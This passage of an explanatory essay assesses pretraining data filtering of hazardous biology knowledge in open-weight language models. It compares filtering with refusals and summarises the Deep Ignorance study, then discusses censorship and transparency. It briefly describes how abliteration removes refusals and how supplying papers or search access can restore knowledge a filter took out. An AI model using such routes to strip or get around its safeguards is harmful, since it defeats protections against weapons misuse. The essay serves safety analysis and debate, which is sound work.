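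The safety-gap formula, which multiplies a model's dangerous knowledge by its compliance rate, shows how filtering differs from refusals. Refusals lower only the compliance rate, and abliteration raises it again, while filtering lowers the knowledge score. Suppose an uncensored copy complies with 95% of requests. With a knowledge score of 85%, its dangerous ability is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If filtering reduced the knowledge score to 25%, the level of guessing, it would be about 0.24.

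The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of technical terms and could then check those documents with a trained classifier. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and compared them.

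The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous subjects and about as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtering remained effective for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as existing defences added after pretraining. Refusals are far easier to undo, since abliteration removes them without any new training text.

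The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. A larger drawback was that it also discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in the conversation, so someone who connects it to a search engine or gives it the right papers can restore part of what the filter removed.

Other results are mixed. Chen and colleagues also found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in gpt-oss. These results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much text they removed. Casper and colleagues suggest, from the evidence so far, that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to work badly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such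 as toxic language.

It is also unclear whether filtering can do much about hacking, the ability that has made the newest open-weight models more worrying. Attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as repairing it, so a developer that filtered out this knowledge would have a worse programming assistant, and defenders would lose a tool. Filtering may also work less well on larger models. GLM-5.3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless ones.

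### Is this just better-hidden censorship?

People who distrust commercial models have good reason to dislike this remedy. When a model refuses, users at least know that something is missing. A filtered model may give a vague or mistaken answer, and users won't know that a developer removed the relevant text. Ball and Hackemann fear this kind of control most. Older filters have also accidentally discarded a disproportionate amount of minority writing.

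Developers could filter training data openly by publishing the subjects they exclude, how much text they remove and the model's scores with and without the filter, while withholding the dangerous documents. Outsiders could then check whether a filter for weapons had also removed ordinary medicine or the history of a war. Some makers of open training datasets already release the code they use to select text.

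Publishing a filter's rules is not enough, because what the filter excludes also matters. China's national standard is public, and it still excludes text for undermining national unity. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is useful to few people and could help someone kill a great many. Knowledge of a massacre or an independence movement helps citizens judge their governments, and no comparable danger justifies hiding it. Someone can therefore consistently support filtering the pathogen information and oppose filtering the political information, as long as the pathogen filter stays narrow and outsiders can inspect it.

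The gap in the protection also makes filtering a less severe form of censorship, because a biologist with a legitimate need can give the model the missing papers to work with. But anyone else who has the papers can do the same, which makes the filter less safe.

Researchers could test whether a filter aimed at weapons also changes a model's politics. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models that differ mainly in the text removed. Researchers could give both the same further training, ask them matched political questions, and compare their answers.
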